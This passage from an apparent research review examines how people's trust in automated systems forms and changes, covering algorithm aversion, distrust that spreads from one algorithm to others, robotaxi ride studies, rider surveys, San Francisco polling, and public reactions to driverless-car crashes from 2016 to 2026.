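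Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, found the same three types among 130 people working with a threat detector that was right only 62% to 70% of the time. The trust of 91 people followed the model, 25 were disbelievers and 14 were oscillators. Judging by each group's average weights, disbelievers counted a failure about 15 times as heavily as a success, while the 91 gave successes slightly more weight than failures. The 91 also had such large starting values of α and β that, for a person with the group's average values, one failure would lower trust by about a third of a point out of 100, compared with more than 17 points for the imaginary rider.

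The disbelievers checked the detector's advice for themselves in 78% of trials, compared with 51% for the 91 people who followed the model. They did not score significantly better at finding threats, and they did worse at a simultaneous steering task. Chung and Yang could predict a person's type from personality and expectations with 70% accuracy, the same as guessing that everyone follows the model.

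The model leaves out a good deal:

- It treats every failure alike, so a missed turning counts as much as a crash.
- It assumes that the machine's ability never changes and that people learn at once whether it succeeded, which suits a picture test better than a surgical robot.
- It ignores the person's own performance, although the 2021 experiment found that this matters.
- Only the number of successes and failures affects where trust ends up, not their order.

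Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021), in *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, tested whether early impressions last. They showed 42 students videos of automated driving. The first ten in each session were all successes for one group and all failures for the other, and the next 20 contained one, four or six failures. The students' stated trust quickly adjusted to the car's accuracy, but whether they said they would take over the controls still depended on the first ten videos. First impressions may therefore affect people's actions for longer than their stated trust.

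The model also leaves out time. If the rider's trust falls to 0.64, it stays there until her next ride, however long that takes. Yet public opinion recovered after a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, even though most people had no good rides of their own to raise their trust.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

None of these experiments can show whether people judge machines more harshly than they judge each other, because none compared the machine with a person. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) made that comparison. In its first study, 361 people played the part of a business school admissions officer. They used real applications to forecast how each student had ranked against classmates, as a percentile. A statistical model made forecasts from the same information.

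Before the paid round, one group made 15 practice forecasts and saw how they turned out. A second group saw the model's forecasts and results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for the next ten students. Each forecast within five percentiles of the actual result earned a dollar.

In all five studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, the model forecast more accurately than people did. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's when they forecast students' success, and 90–97% larger when they forecast how American states ranked for airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Of the 741 people who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model do better, and they too tended to reject it. Among people who saw the model do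 better, the drop in choosing it was statistically significant in three of the four studies with a comparison group.

Seeing the model err reduced confidence in it in every study that tested this, but seeing a human err reduced confidence in the human in only one of four studies. In the first study, confidence in the model averaged about 3.1 out of 5 among people who had not seen its forecasts and about 2.6 among those who had. Those who had seen the forecasts were about equally confident in the model and the human, and most chose the human. The effect also appeared when the human was a stranger, so pride in one's own judgement can't be the only cause.

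Part of this behaviour is easy to defend. The model's forecasts of students' ranks missed by about 23 percentiles on average, which must have disappointed anyone who expected precision. People who had seen only those forecasts could not have known that their own would miss by an average of about 27. Those who had seen both sets did know, and most of them had less excuse for behaving this way.

Other researchers have found the opposite, algorithm appreciation, in which people prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found it when people made numerical estimates (cited in Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023, *Algorithmic Transference*). Forecasting a percentile is also a numerical estimate, so the kind of task can't fully explain why the findings differ.

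Timing explains more of the difference between the two findings. Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion in people who had just watched an algorithm make mistakes. Participants who had not seen the algorithm perform had more confidence in it than in the human. This suggests that people start out neutral or favourable towards an algorithm and turn against it when it errs.

Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) found that people favour algorithms when objectivity matters and resist them for tasks that seem subjective. Berger and colleagues (2021) found that bad advice reduced reliance on an algorithm more than reliance on a person, unless the algorithm could learn. This exception makes sense because people expect a human, but not a fixed formula, to improve after a mistake.

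*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports three further forecasting studies, in which people were more willing to use an algorithm they knew to be imperfect if they could adjust its forecasts even slightly. This fits the survey support for systems that can switch between human and machine control. But a passenger who grabs the wheel might do far more harm than someone who slightly adjusts a forecast.

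### Repairing trust

Chung and Yang list apologies, expressions of regret, denials, explanations and promises among the ways of restoring trust after a failure. In the Beta model, none of these would raise trust, because only another success does. They can work only by changing how people interpret the failure.

An apology is evidence about intentions, so it makes more sense from the company that built a car than from the car. An explanation can limit what people infer from an error. For example, if a robotaxi misread a temporary road sign and engineers have since fixed the fault, the error is weaker evidence about the next ride. A promise to improve depends on people believing the system can improve, and the result from Berger and colleagues suggests this belief matters.

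Further successes do not all raise trust equally. In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024) had students supervise a simulated robot that collected objects from grocery shelves. The robot succeeded in 97% of its attempts at easy objects and 75% of its attempts at objects that an obstacle made hard to reach. Students could let the robot try or take over with a joystick, and they lost points if they let it try and it failed. From 33 students' decisions, the researchers estimated how often trust moved between two levels, high and low.

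| What the robot did | Change in trust | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded at a hard task | Low to high | 0.64 (±0.27) |
| Succeeded at an easy task | Low to high | 0 (±0.09) |
| Failed at a hard task | High to low | 0.33 (±0.07) |
| Failed at an easy task | High to low | 0.71 (±0.19) |
| Asked for help with a hard task | Low to high | 0.13 (±0.17) |

Trust recovered after the robot succeeded at a hard task, but not after it succeeded at an easy one. Failing at an easy task damaged trust more than failing at a hard one. These estimates are very uncertain because low trust was uncommon, and the apparent benefit of asking for help may not be real. The students also let the robot attempt easy objects nearly every time, regardless of how much they trusted it, so their behaviour on easy tasks revealed little about their trust.

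In a second experiment with 18 people, a robot that asked for help with hard objects whenever it estimated that the person's trust was low earned a median score of 84, compared with 69 for a robot that never asked. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from estimating trust, because a robot that asked for help with some hard objects at random might also have done better than one that never asked.

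People may react this way because they judge machines by what humans find hard. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes the abstract of a paper whose experiments support this explanation. People inferred too much from an AI's failures at tasks humans find easy and from its successes at tasks humans find hard. A person who can't count the chairs in a room probably can't do accounts either, but an AI might be able to. A success at a hard task may therefore restore more trust than the system deserves, and a silly mistake may destroy trust in a system that is good at its job.

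### Transfer of distrust between systems

People who read about one system's failure often have to deal with a different system. Longoni, Cian and Kyung studied this in 13 experiments with 3,724 participants. They found that people generalise from one algorithm's failure to other algorithms more than from one person's failure to other people, an effect they call algorithmic transference.

The researchers used real cases. One article described a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care the state had cut from 56 hours a week to 32 without explanation. Half of the participants read that an algorithm had made the decision, and the others read that a person had. Both groups then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely an algorithm or a person doing the same job in Kentucky was to make wrong calculations.

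| Experiment | Another algorithm will fail | Another person will fail |
|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits (online sample) | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| Social security (nationally representative sample) | 4.81 | 4.30 |
| Fraud checks (technology specialists) | 5.30 | 4.78 |
| Unemployment benefits (online sample) | 5.44 | 4.77 |

The difference is consistent but modest, at about half a point or a little more. The human officials also drew suspicion, since every average in the last column is above the midpoint of 4.

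The first three experiments lacked a control group in which participants read about no failure. If participants already thought that algorithms make more mistakes than officials, the same gap would appear without any transfer. The fourth experiment partly addressed this problem by telling all participants that 35–40% of unemployment benefit calculations are wrong, and the gap remained.

Longoni and colleagues argue that people see algorithms as all alike. In their fourth experiment, participants rated algorithms 5.60 out of 7 for similarity to one another and officials 4.46, and this difference statistically accounted for most of the gap in expected failure. Knowledge of AI, measured with a 16-question test, made no difference. In a further experiment, the gap disappeared when participants read that the failing algorithm or official belonged to a group whose members had little in common.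 This is the best evidence for the explanation, because a general dislike of algorithms should have produced a gap even then.

People may stop applying for help if they distrust the system that handles claims. A claimant usually can't choose whether a person or a program handles her case, so she may avoid the program by not claiming at all. Michigan's automated system wrongly charged tens of thousands of residents with fraud. A person in another state who reads about it might decide that claiming unemployment benefits is too dangerous, even if her own state uses a different and better program.

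Whether people are wrong to generalise from one AI system's error to other systems depends on what the systems share. Longoni and colleagues point out that government agencies build their own systems or buy them from different companies, so one agency's failure is weak evidence about another's system. But if all the cars in a robotaxi fleet run the same software, an error by one is good evidence about the rest, whereas one taxi driver's error is not evidence about other drivers. The robotaxi's error is much weaker evidence about a rival company's cars.

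## Whether riding in or using a system changes minds

Robotaxis and chatbots now have enough users for researchers to study trust outside the laboratory. Most studies either survey the same people before and after a ride or compare users with non-users. Two randomised experiments, one with an algorithmic boss and one with ChatGPT, give stronger evidence on whether using a system changes trust.

### First rides and street crossings

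In *An Exploration of Users' Trust in and Willingness to Pay*, Wang, Hu and colleagues measured the trust of 30 people aged 18 to 36 before and after their first ride in a self-driving vehicle. In late 2023, the participants travelled 15 kilometres through Guangzhou in a commercial taxi with nobody at the wheel, run by the Chinese company Pony.ai. Their average trust rose by 0.74 on a scale from 1 to 7 (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 1.13). Willingness to use and pay for the service rose by 0.69 on a similar scale among men but did not rise among women, only ten of whom took part.

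The taxi ride raised trust by about 12% of the scale, much more than in the laboratory. In the picture-memory experiment by Yang and colleagues, one piece of good advice raised trust by one or two points out of 100. But a 40-minute ride contains dozens of small successes, at every junction and lane change. Nothing went wrong on any of the rides, and two experimenters sat in the car with each passenger. Someone riding alone at night might take longer to relax. Some of the increase may also be politeness towards the researchers.

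Pedestrians also gain experience with autonomous cars. Chang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis*, had 33 people spend 20 minutes walking back and forth over a zebra crossing with no traffic light while robotaxis and ordinary traffic went by. Pony.ai supplied one car, which drove through the crossing repeatedly. The researchers introduced it as fully unmanned, although it had a safety driver in the front, who never intervened.

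The paper's abstract reports that trust rose significantly, but the before-and-after difference was not significant on its own (p = 0.2). Trust rose more among people who scored high on a questionnaire about how safe they felt crossing in front of self-driving cars. However, participants filled in that questionnaire after the crossings, and anyone whose trust had just risen would probably score high on it.

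Pedestrians who admitted to careless habits, such as crossing without looking, trusted the cars more than careful pedestrians did. Chang and colleagues suggest that this is because careless people gave the cars more chances to brake for them. If that were right, careless people's trust should have grown more than careful people's during the 20 minutes, but the researchers found no significant evidence that it did.

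A South Korean pilot produced a larger change. From January to March 2023, self-driving cars gave passengers free rides around a 24-kilometre route between tourist sights in Gangneung. Park and Son (2025), in *The Impact of Robotaxi Service Experience on Perceived Safety in Autonomous Driving*, asked riders before and after the trip how safe they thought autonomous driving was, on a scale from 1 (very safe) to 5 (very unsafe). The average improved from 2.85, close to neutral, to 2.06, close to "safe". The ride accounted for about 39% of the variation in the ratings after allowing for lasting differences between people (effect size 0.389). Men and women changed by similar amounts. Afterwards, 77% said they would use a self-driving taxi or bus, 19% were unsure and nobody refused.

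The service carried 105 people, but only 53 adults gave usable answers, and the other riders may have been less impressed. Riders had also booked the trip themselves, so probably few were very afraid of it. Son is chief technology officer of the company that built the cars, which is another reason to want the study repeated independently.

A ride can also make attitudes worse. In *Before and after riding*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 161 people before and after a trip on an autonomous shuttle on open roads in Dunedin, Florida, and recorded how the shuttle drove, including how often it braked abruptly. An unsatisfactory ride worsened people's attitudes to meeting the shuttle on the street, on foot or in a car, more than their attitudes to riding in it. Abrupt braking worried people more when they thought of themselves as drivers sharing the road with the shuttle than when they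 thought of themselves as pedestrians or passengers. This makes sense because abrupt braking jolts a passenger, but a driver behind may hit the shuttle.

First-hand experience therefore seems to raise trust when the system performs well and lower it when it performs badly. The gains in China and Korea came from cars that drove well, and a city that invites the public to try an unreliable shuttle may lose support. None of the three robotaxi studies reports whether the change lasted for weeks or months.

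### Riders and non-riders

In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, 5% had ridden in a driverless car. Of these riders, 40% said they would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, compared with 5% of people who had never done so. Among all adults, 71% said they would be not too or not at all comfortable.

Two other surveys found even larger gaps. In August 2024, the market research firm J.D. Power surveyed 773 people in five American cities with robotaxis and 3,000 people nationally. It found that 76% of riders had confidence in fully self-driving vehicles, compared with 20% of the general public (ITS Digest, *Most Consumers Have Positive Experience with Robotaxis*, 2024). *Trust in the wild* (Guirado, Oum and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 811 San Francisco Bay Area residents for the University of California, Berkeley. In that survey, 82% of robotaxi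 passengers trusted the vehicles to be safe, and the paper compares its sample with a national figure of 13%.

| Survey | Measure | Riders | Non-riders in places with robotaxis | National figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 2026 | Extremely or very comfortable | 40% | Not reported | 5% (non-riders) |
| J.D. Power, 2024 | Confident | 76% | 34% | 20% |
| Berkeley, 2026 | Trust the vehicles to be safe | 82% | 43–45% | 13% |

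Part of each gap is probably a selection effect. To show how large it might be, the table below uses Pew's figures to estimate how many riders would have been comfortable before their first ride, assuming that non-riders' comfort never changed.

| How much likelier comfortable people were to take a ride | Riders already comfortable | Increase due to riding |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 5% | 35 points |
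| 3 times | About 15% | About 25 points |
| 5 times | About 24% | About 16 points |
| 9 times | About 40% | None |

A ninefold difference would explain the whole gap even if no ride had changed anyone's mind. Selection that strong is conceivable for a service that most Americans would have to travel to another city to try. Given the before-and-after studies, the truth is probably in the middle rows.

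The same pattern appears with other AI tools. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI* found that 26% of people who use AI weekly see it as a risk to society, compared with 56% of people who do not use it. The institute says that people who trust AI use it more, and that people who use it more come to trust it. A single survey cannot separate these two effects.

Comparing riders with their neighbours removes some of the selection bias, because both groups live where the cars operate. The gap then falls from 56 points to 42 in the J.D. Power survey, and from 69 to about 38 in the Berkeley one. But neighbours who haven't ridden may have avoided the cars on purpose, so these smaller gaps are probably still larger than the effect of riding.

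The non-riders in these places also had more trust than the national public. Guirado and colleagues suggest that seeing the cars on the street raises trust, but they add that the Bay Area may simply attract people who like technology. Their headline figure is that 61% of the sample trusted the vehicles, but passengers made up 46% of that sample, and a smaller share of passengers would have lowered the figure.

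In the Berkeley survey, passengers worried less than pedestrians and cyclists about the system malfunctioning (45% compared with 63%), but about 55% of every group worried about unpredictable human behaviour. This is harder to explain by a general liking for technology, and if passengers were just more relaxed people, they should have worried less about both. We would expect this pattern if passengers had learned something about the system from their rides but nothing new about other drivers. It could also arise if people who fear malfunctions avoid robotaxis, so it strengthens the case that riding changes minds but doesn't prove it.

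### San Francisco from 2023 to 2026

In San Francisco, opinion changed across a whole city. GrowSF, a local advocacy group that favours the vehicles, asked voters whether they supported or opposed allowing fully driverless vehicles to operate on the city's roads and carry passengers. GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025) gives these results:

| Answer | September 2023 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
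| Strongly support | 19% | 38% |
| Somewhat support | 25% | 29% |
| Somewhat oppose | 16% | 13% |
| Strongly oppose | 35% | 16% |

Total support rose from 44% to 67%, and opposition fell from 51% to 29%. The 2025 poll of 802 voters had a margin of error of 3.5 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the 23-point rise.

The question's wording is neutral, and if GrowSF asked it the same way both times, any slant should have affected both results. The group's politics matter more for what it publishes and how it interprets the numbers. In *Everybody loves Waymo* (2025), a commentary on the city's largest robotaxi company, GrowSF tells the city government to embrace innovation because public opinion will follow. It also claims that the most vocal critics have been won over, but two polls of different people cannot show that any critic changed their mind.

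In a 2026 *San Francisco Chronicle* poll of 1,077 registered voters, reported in an article that Mass Transit reprinted, 42% considered self-driving cars a good thing, 18% were negative and 39% had mixed feelings. The favourable share was lower than in GrowSF's poll, which did not offer a middle answer, but among people who took a side, 70% were favourable in both polls. Many of the people GrowSF counted as supporters or opponents therefore probably have doubts.

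There are several possible explanations for the rise between 2023 and 2025:

- More residents had taken a ride. This is unlikely to be enough by itself. Even if a ride raised support by 38 points, the full gap between passengers and their neighbours in the Berkeley survey, about 60% of the city's voters would have had to take their first ride between the two polls.
- People who never rode still saw the cars every day. In *From Trial to Deployment* (2025), a survey about autonomous taxis already in service, more than 76% of respondents agreed that seeing widespread use increased their trust. People are not always good judges of what changed their opinions, though.
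- The first poll may have caught opinion at a low point. It followed several publicised incidents, particularly with cars from Waymo's rival Cruise, whose licence California suspended soon afterwards.
- News about safety may have persuaded people. When GrowSF asked supporters for their reasons, 30% said the cars were safer than human drivers and 16% said they were safer than ride-hailing. Nobody can learn an accident rate from a few quiet trips, so some of this belief must come from what people read or heard.
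- Opinion may have improved everywhere. GrowSF did not poll a comparable city without robotaxis, so a national change would look the same as a local one.

The most plausible explanation is that support started low and people then spent two years seeing the cars drive without much trouble. Later problems do not seem to have reversed the change. In December 2025, power cuts left hundreds of Waymo cars stuck at junctions because they could not cope without traffic lights, but the *Chronicle* still found more than twice as many voters in favour as against.

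### An algorithm as the boss

Unlike the studies above, a field experiment by Yotam Margalit of King's College London and Shir Raviv of Tel Aviv University assigned experience at random. It tested whether people who deal with an algorithm in their own lives change their minds about the government using algorithms. King's College London summarised the experiment in *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026).

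In February 2023, Margalit and Raviv hired American workers through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. The workers first answered a survey about whether an algorithm should replace a human official in decisions such as where to send police patrols, whom to release on parole and who should get food stamps. The researchers then offered further work of two kinds. One job was to catalogue short texts for $1. The other, which almost anyone would prefer, was to rate comments for $3 and was advertised as suiting people who could see the bigger picture.

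Three days later, each worker learned which job she had got. The researchers varied three things at random:

- Half of the workers read that an algorithm had chosen their job, and half that a named member of staff had.
- Some learned that they had been judged suitable for the better job, and others that they had not.
- The comments they then had to read were mostly favourable to AI, mostly unfavourable to AI, or about fashion.

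Whatever the job was called, everyone read eight comments and rated each on a scale from very negative to very positive. Seven of the eight AI comments leaned the same way and one leaned the other way, which let the researchers check that people were paying attention. Four to seven days later, the researchers invited the workers to what appeared to be an unrelated survey from a different employer, which repeated the questions about government. Of the 2,375 workers invited, 1,502 completed it.

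Having an algorithm as boss made people less satisfied with their job and led them to put less effort into it, and they may also have made more mistakes. But it did not change their support for algorithms in public policy. On the researchers' standardised scale, the estimated effect ranged from 0.001 to 0.010, depending on the statistical model, and was never significant. This was true whether the algorithm had given them the better job or turned them down. Most had noticed that their boss was an algorithm, since 73% later identified it correctly.

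Reading about AI did change the workers' views. Compared with comments about fashion, favourable comments about AI raised support by 0.043 to 0.045 on the same scale, at least four times the largest estimate for having an algorithmic boss. Workers who had read about AI's benefits were 12 percentage points more likely to support using it to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building, while those who had read about its risks were 8 points less likely to support this. Favourable comments moved initial sceptics towards support, and unfavourable comments moved initial supporters away from it. Views on parole and restraining orders, where support for algorithms was lowest, hardly changed.

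This is strong evidence that brief contact with one algorithm does not automatically change people's political views. It is weaker evidence that information changes minds more than experience does in general, because the two treatments were not equally relevant. The comments were about what AI might do to society, which is close to the survey's subject. The boss made one decision about a $2 bonus, and the workers never found out whether it was right. A robotaxi passenger, by contrast, watches the car succeed or fail at the task she is judging. The workers were also paid to evaluate the comments, so they probably read them more carefully than most people read the news.

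### Using ChatGPT for work

A British experiment found that using a system improves attitudes to it. For *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) recruited 1,041 working-age adults in July 2023 who already had ChatGPT accounts. Everyone had to improve an email about a workplace dispute, judge how persuasive two opposing texts were and answer questions about a difficult passage. The researchers encouraged 504 randomly chosen participants to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to. They then asked both groups about AI, their jobs and what the government should do.

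Using ChatGPT made people less hostile to AI and no more worried about losing their jobs, although the researchers had predicted that it would increase both hostility and worry. Members of the ChatGPT group were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to say that AI benefited people like them or had more benefits than drawbacks. They were 7 to 10 points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some forms of it.

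Although participants had accounts, most were not enthusiasts. Only 30% used ChatGPT at least once a week, and 23% had never used it. But the researchers asked for opinions at the end of a session of about 28 minutes, so it is unknown whether the effect lasted even a day. *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (University of St.Gallen, 2025) also cautions that people may become more worried about their jobs as companies use more capable AI.

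The British result seems to contradict the American one, because a short experience did change a policy view. The simplest explanation is that the ChatGPT users were in control and got useful help, while the American workers were subject to an algorithm's decision. The British policy question was also more closely related to the experience. Someone who has just found ChatGPT useful has a direct reason to oppose limits on it, but being turned down by an algorithm for a rating job has little to do with where the police should patrol.

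### From personal comfort to public support

Becoming comfortable with a system seems most likely to lead people to support it when they are judging the same kind of system they used. The ChatGPT experiment is the best evidence for this, and San Francisco's experience is consistent with it. The American experiment suggests that comfort with one use does little to build support for others, especially those where the government can punish people. Popular robotaxis would therefore probably do little to help a city win support for an algorithm that assesses benefit claims.

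A good experience with a system removes only some objections, even to that system. The British participants who used ChatGPT became more supportive of government retraining programmes, although they were no more worried about their own jobs. Haslberger and colleagues think the participants expected AI to be good for themselves but hard on others. Similarly, passengers can't learn from a smooth ride how driverless cars will affect taxi drivers. According to UC San Diego's *Americans Don't Just Fear Driverless Cars Will Crash*, many Americans judge the cars as a social and economic change, and ask who benefits and who loses.

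San Francisco's remaining divisions fit this account. Only 25% of self-described progressives in the *Chronicle* poll called self-driving cars a good thing, compared with 54% of moderates, although both groups share the streets with the same cars. Jeffrey Tumlin, the city's former transport chief, attributes progressives' suspicion to the threat to jobs, and he also complains that empty cars add to traffic. More rides might reassure people who fear a crash but are unlikely to satisfy those who object to the traffic or the loss of work.

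The ride studies don't show how many people fall into each group. The Guangzhou researchers asked about trust and willingness to pay, and the Gangneung researchers asked about safety, future use and expected benefits. Neither team reports asking whether the city should allow more of the cars. To measure how often comfort leads to support, researchers would need to offer rides to randomly chosen residents, including reluctant ones, and ask them that question some months later.

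## What driverless-car crashes did to public trust

Most people have never ridden in a driverless car, so the demonstrations they know best are often crashes in the news. The clearest case is the death of Elaine Herzberg, 49, in Tempe, Arizona. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing in autonomous mode hit her as she walked a bicycle across a four-lane road. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving vehicle.

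A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if the automation failed. According to the human-factors specialist Green, in *Death By Uber 1*, she had completed 72 routine laps of the test circuit before the crash, and the system meant to detect pedestrians was faulty. So many routine laps may have encouraged her to trust the car too much. Prosecutors charged Vasquez, while Uber escaped liability. Uber stopped its tests in Tempe and three other cities.

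### The survey that was already running

About two weeks before the crash that killed Herzberg, Tapiro, Wyman and colleagues happened to begin an online survey of American adults' views on self-driving cars, with a particular interest in pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. The survey, reported in *Automated Vehicle Failure* (2022), stayed open until 30 April and collected 1,409 responses.

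After the crash that killed Herzberg, people's general impression of driverless cars, trust in them, acceptance of them and rating of their safety all fell significantly. Impression, trust and acceptance returned to their earlier levels in about a month, but perceived safety was still down when the survey closed six weeks after her death.

The timing makes this better evidence than most, because nobody wrote the questions with the crash in mind and people who answered beforehand could not have anticipated it. But different people answered before and after the crash. Tapiro and colleagues accounted for age, gender, education, place of residence and usual means of transport, although the news itself could still have changed who responded.

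The recovery is less certain than the fall. If responses arrived at a steady rate, about 350 people answered before the crash and about 170 in each week after it. With groups that small, the survey could easily miss a remaining drop of several percentage points.

In a second crash, on 23 March, a Tesla Model X hit a highway median near Mountain View, California, and its driver died. Tesla said that Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that a person must supervise, had been on moments before. Only answers from the five days between the crashes show the effect of the Tempe crash alone.

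Trust recovered but perceived safety did not, perhaps because people may conclude that the cars are more dangerous than they had thought and still, once the story has left the news, feel much as they did before about depending on them. Six weeks is too short to tell whether the lower safety rating lasted.

### Polls and tweets in spring 2018

Three other sources compare opinion before and after the crash. Morning Consult's *Americans Less Trusting of Self-Driving Safety Following High-Profile Accidents* (2018) reports two polls of about 2,200 adults each. *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (Korosec, 2018) gives results from AAA, the American motoring association, which regularly asks drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle. *Effects of the autonomous vehicle crashes on public perception of the technology* (Penmetsa,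 Sheinidashtegol and colleagues, 2021) analyses 1.7 million tweets.

| Source | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult | Adults who think self-driving cars less safe than human drivers | 36% (January) | 50% (29 March to 1 April) |
| AAA | Drivers too afraid to ride in one | 63% (December 2017) | 73% (April) |
| Penmetsa and colleagues | Negative tweets about self-driving technology | 14% (previous 15 days) | 46% (following 15 days) |

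All three moved in the same direction, and all three include the effect of the Tesla crash.

In the Morning Consult polls, the share who thought self-driving cars *safer* than human drivers fell by only 6 points, from 33% to 27%. On balance, more than half of the 14-point rise in "less safe" came from people who had previously rated the two equal or given no opinion. The crash seems to have led undecided people to form a view more than it changed the minds of people who thought self-driving cars safer. Only 60% of respondents had come across at least some news about the Uber crash. If nobody else changed their mind, the "less safe" share rose by about 23 points among those 60%.

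The tweets showed the largest change but are the weakest evidence about trust. Penmetsa and colleagues used sentiment analysis, which scores the wording of a text as positive or negative. "Self-driving car kills woman" would probably score as negative whether the writer was frightened or just passing on the news. A few people who tweet a lot can also change the total even if nobody else's opinion changes.

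The ten-point rise in fear that AAA found is more than chance would usually produce between samples of about 1,000. Fear rose most among millennials, from 49% to 64%, though they had been less afraid than average. But overall fear had fallen from 78% to 63% during 2017, so AAA's last survey before the crash came when fear was unusually low, and some of the increase may have been a return to normal.

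### The Tesla crash of 2016

The death of a Tesla driver using Autopilot on 7 May 2016 had much less effect. The crash became news on 30 June. Lienert, in *Effect of Tesla Crash on Public Views of Driverless Cars*, reports that the consultancy AlixPartners surveyed more than 1,500 Americans online in mid-July. Interest in self-driving was about three points lower than six weeks earlier, while awareness was about ten points higher, at 81–85%. The Boston Consulting Group surveyed people in the United States, Germany and China in July and found no significant change in opinion over the year.

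AAA's polls show little change either. In early 2016, three out of four drivers were afraid to ride in a self-driving car, according to Automotive Fleet. Fortune (2017) reported a figure of 78% for early 2017, which AAA described as unchanged.

Part of the difference between 2016 and 2018 may come from the questions asked, since people can stay interested in a technology that frightens them. The victims also differed. The Tesla driver had chosen to use Autopilot, so people who would never use it could feel that the crash had nothing to do with them, whereas Herzberg was crossing a road. In AAA's April 2018 poll, 63% of adults expected to feel less safe walking or cycling if self-driving vehicles shared the road. The timing may matter too, because most people were already afraid in 2016, so fewer could become afraid.

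### AAA's polls from 2016 to 2025

AAA's series is long enough to show what happened to public trust after news coverage of the crashes declined. The figures for the later years come from Automotive Fleet's *Most Drivers Remain Fearful of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Teslarati (2024) and F&I and Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025).

| AAA poll | Afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle |
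|---|---|
| Early 2016 | About 75% |
| Early 2017 | 78% |
| December 2017 | 63% |
| April 2018 | 73% |
| Early 2019 | More than 70% |
| 2021 | 54% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| 2023 | 68% |
| 2024 | 66% |
| January 2025 | 61% |

A year after the Tempe crash, fear had barely fallen. This need not contradict the one-month recovery that Tapiro and colleagues found, because AAA's question is closest to their measure of perceived safety, which did not recover. By 2021 fear was well below its level before the crash, so any effect the crash had on the national figure had worn off or been outweighed within three years.

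The largest rise in the table, bigger than the one after Tempe, came between 2022 and 2023. AAA's Greg Brannon said that the organisation had not expected such a dramatic decline in trust, though he pointed to several high-profile crashes. The most notorious robotaxi accident of those years, in October 2023, probably came too late to be among them. A Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, and Cruise ended its driverless service that month. AAA usually publishes its survey early in the year, so the 2024 poll was probably the first after the accident. Fear fell by two points in that poll.

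Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) write in *Rise of the machines* that the Uber and Cruise crashes were each enough to reduce public confidence. AAA's polls support this for Uber but not for Cruise. The Cruise crash could still have reduced confidence in San Francisco, where it happened, without changing national poll results.

Between 2018 and 2025, drivers' fear of self-driving vehicles and their trust in them both fell, while the undecided share nearly quadrupled. In April 2018, 73% of drivers were afraid, 20% would trust a self-driving vehicle and 7% were unsure. In 2025, according to KQAK's *AAA: Drivers Still Wary of Self-Driving Cars*, 61% were afraid, 13% would trust one and 26% were unsure. A change in how AAA collected answers, or in which answers it offered, could explain some of this. The small improvement since 2024 may also be chance, because the 2025 poll of 888 adults had a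 margin of error of 4.4 points, according to Kelley Blue Book.

National opinion has swung by 10 to 15 points both with and without a widely publicized death, so crashes are only one of the things that move it. Throughout these swings, at least half of the drivers AAA polled were afraid of driverless cars.

### Waymo's incidents in 2026

There have been many robotaxi incidents in 2026, mostly less serious than the Tempe crash. A Waymo car struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries, and the National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation. Waymo suspended its Atlanta service when its cars could not cope with flooding (Claims Journal, 2026). After San Francisco's 4 July fireworks, dozens of Waymos got stuck in gridlock, and the mayor asked California for tougher standards (Axios, 2026).

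In the same year, Americans' impression of Waymo became less favourable, while their willingness to consider using it grew faster. These findings in YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) come from BrandIndex, a daily survey of what people think about brands.

These may be different Americans. Someone in a city that has just got the service can now seriously consider using it, while someone far away hears only about stranded cars. One person can also hold both views if she thinks the company is a nuisance but still wants to use the service. In either case, the impression score is a poor guide to how many people will ride. It may not measure fear of crashes either, since a blocked junction can damage a company's reputation without frightening anyone.

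Other surveys from 2026 give a similarly mixed picture. J.D. Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) found that awareness of fully automated vehicles was growing but confidence was not keeping pace. In a survey by the car-services company Cox Automotive, 55% of Americans were open to using robotaxis. Scripps News' *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* reports that a Cox manager, Vanessa Ton, said safety concerns and high-profile incidents had slowed progress. The 55% is probably too high for the whole country. In Cox's survey 18% had used a robotaxi, while only 5% told Pew in February that they had ridden in a driverless car. That gap is too large to be explained by a few months of growth, so Cox's sample probably included too many riders, who tend to be more favourable.

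People who are open to riding in a robotaxi may still prefer a human driver. When YouGov asked 1,002 adults to choose between a robotaxi and a human-driven taxi of equal price and convenience, 78% chose the human driver.

Unlike the Tempe survey, these surveys do not compare people interviewed just before an incident with people interviewed just after it, so they cannot show how much any particular failure hurt Waymo's image.

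### How often Waymo's cars crash

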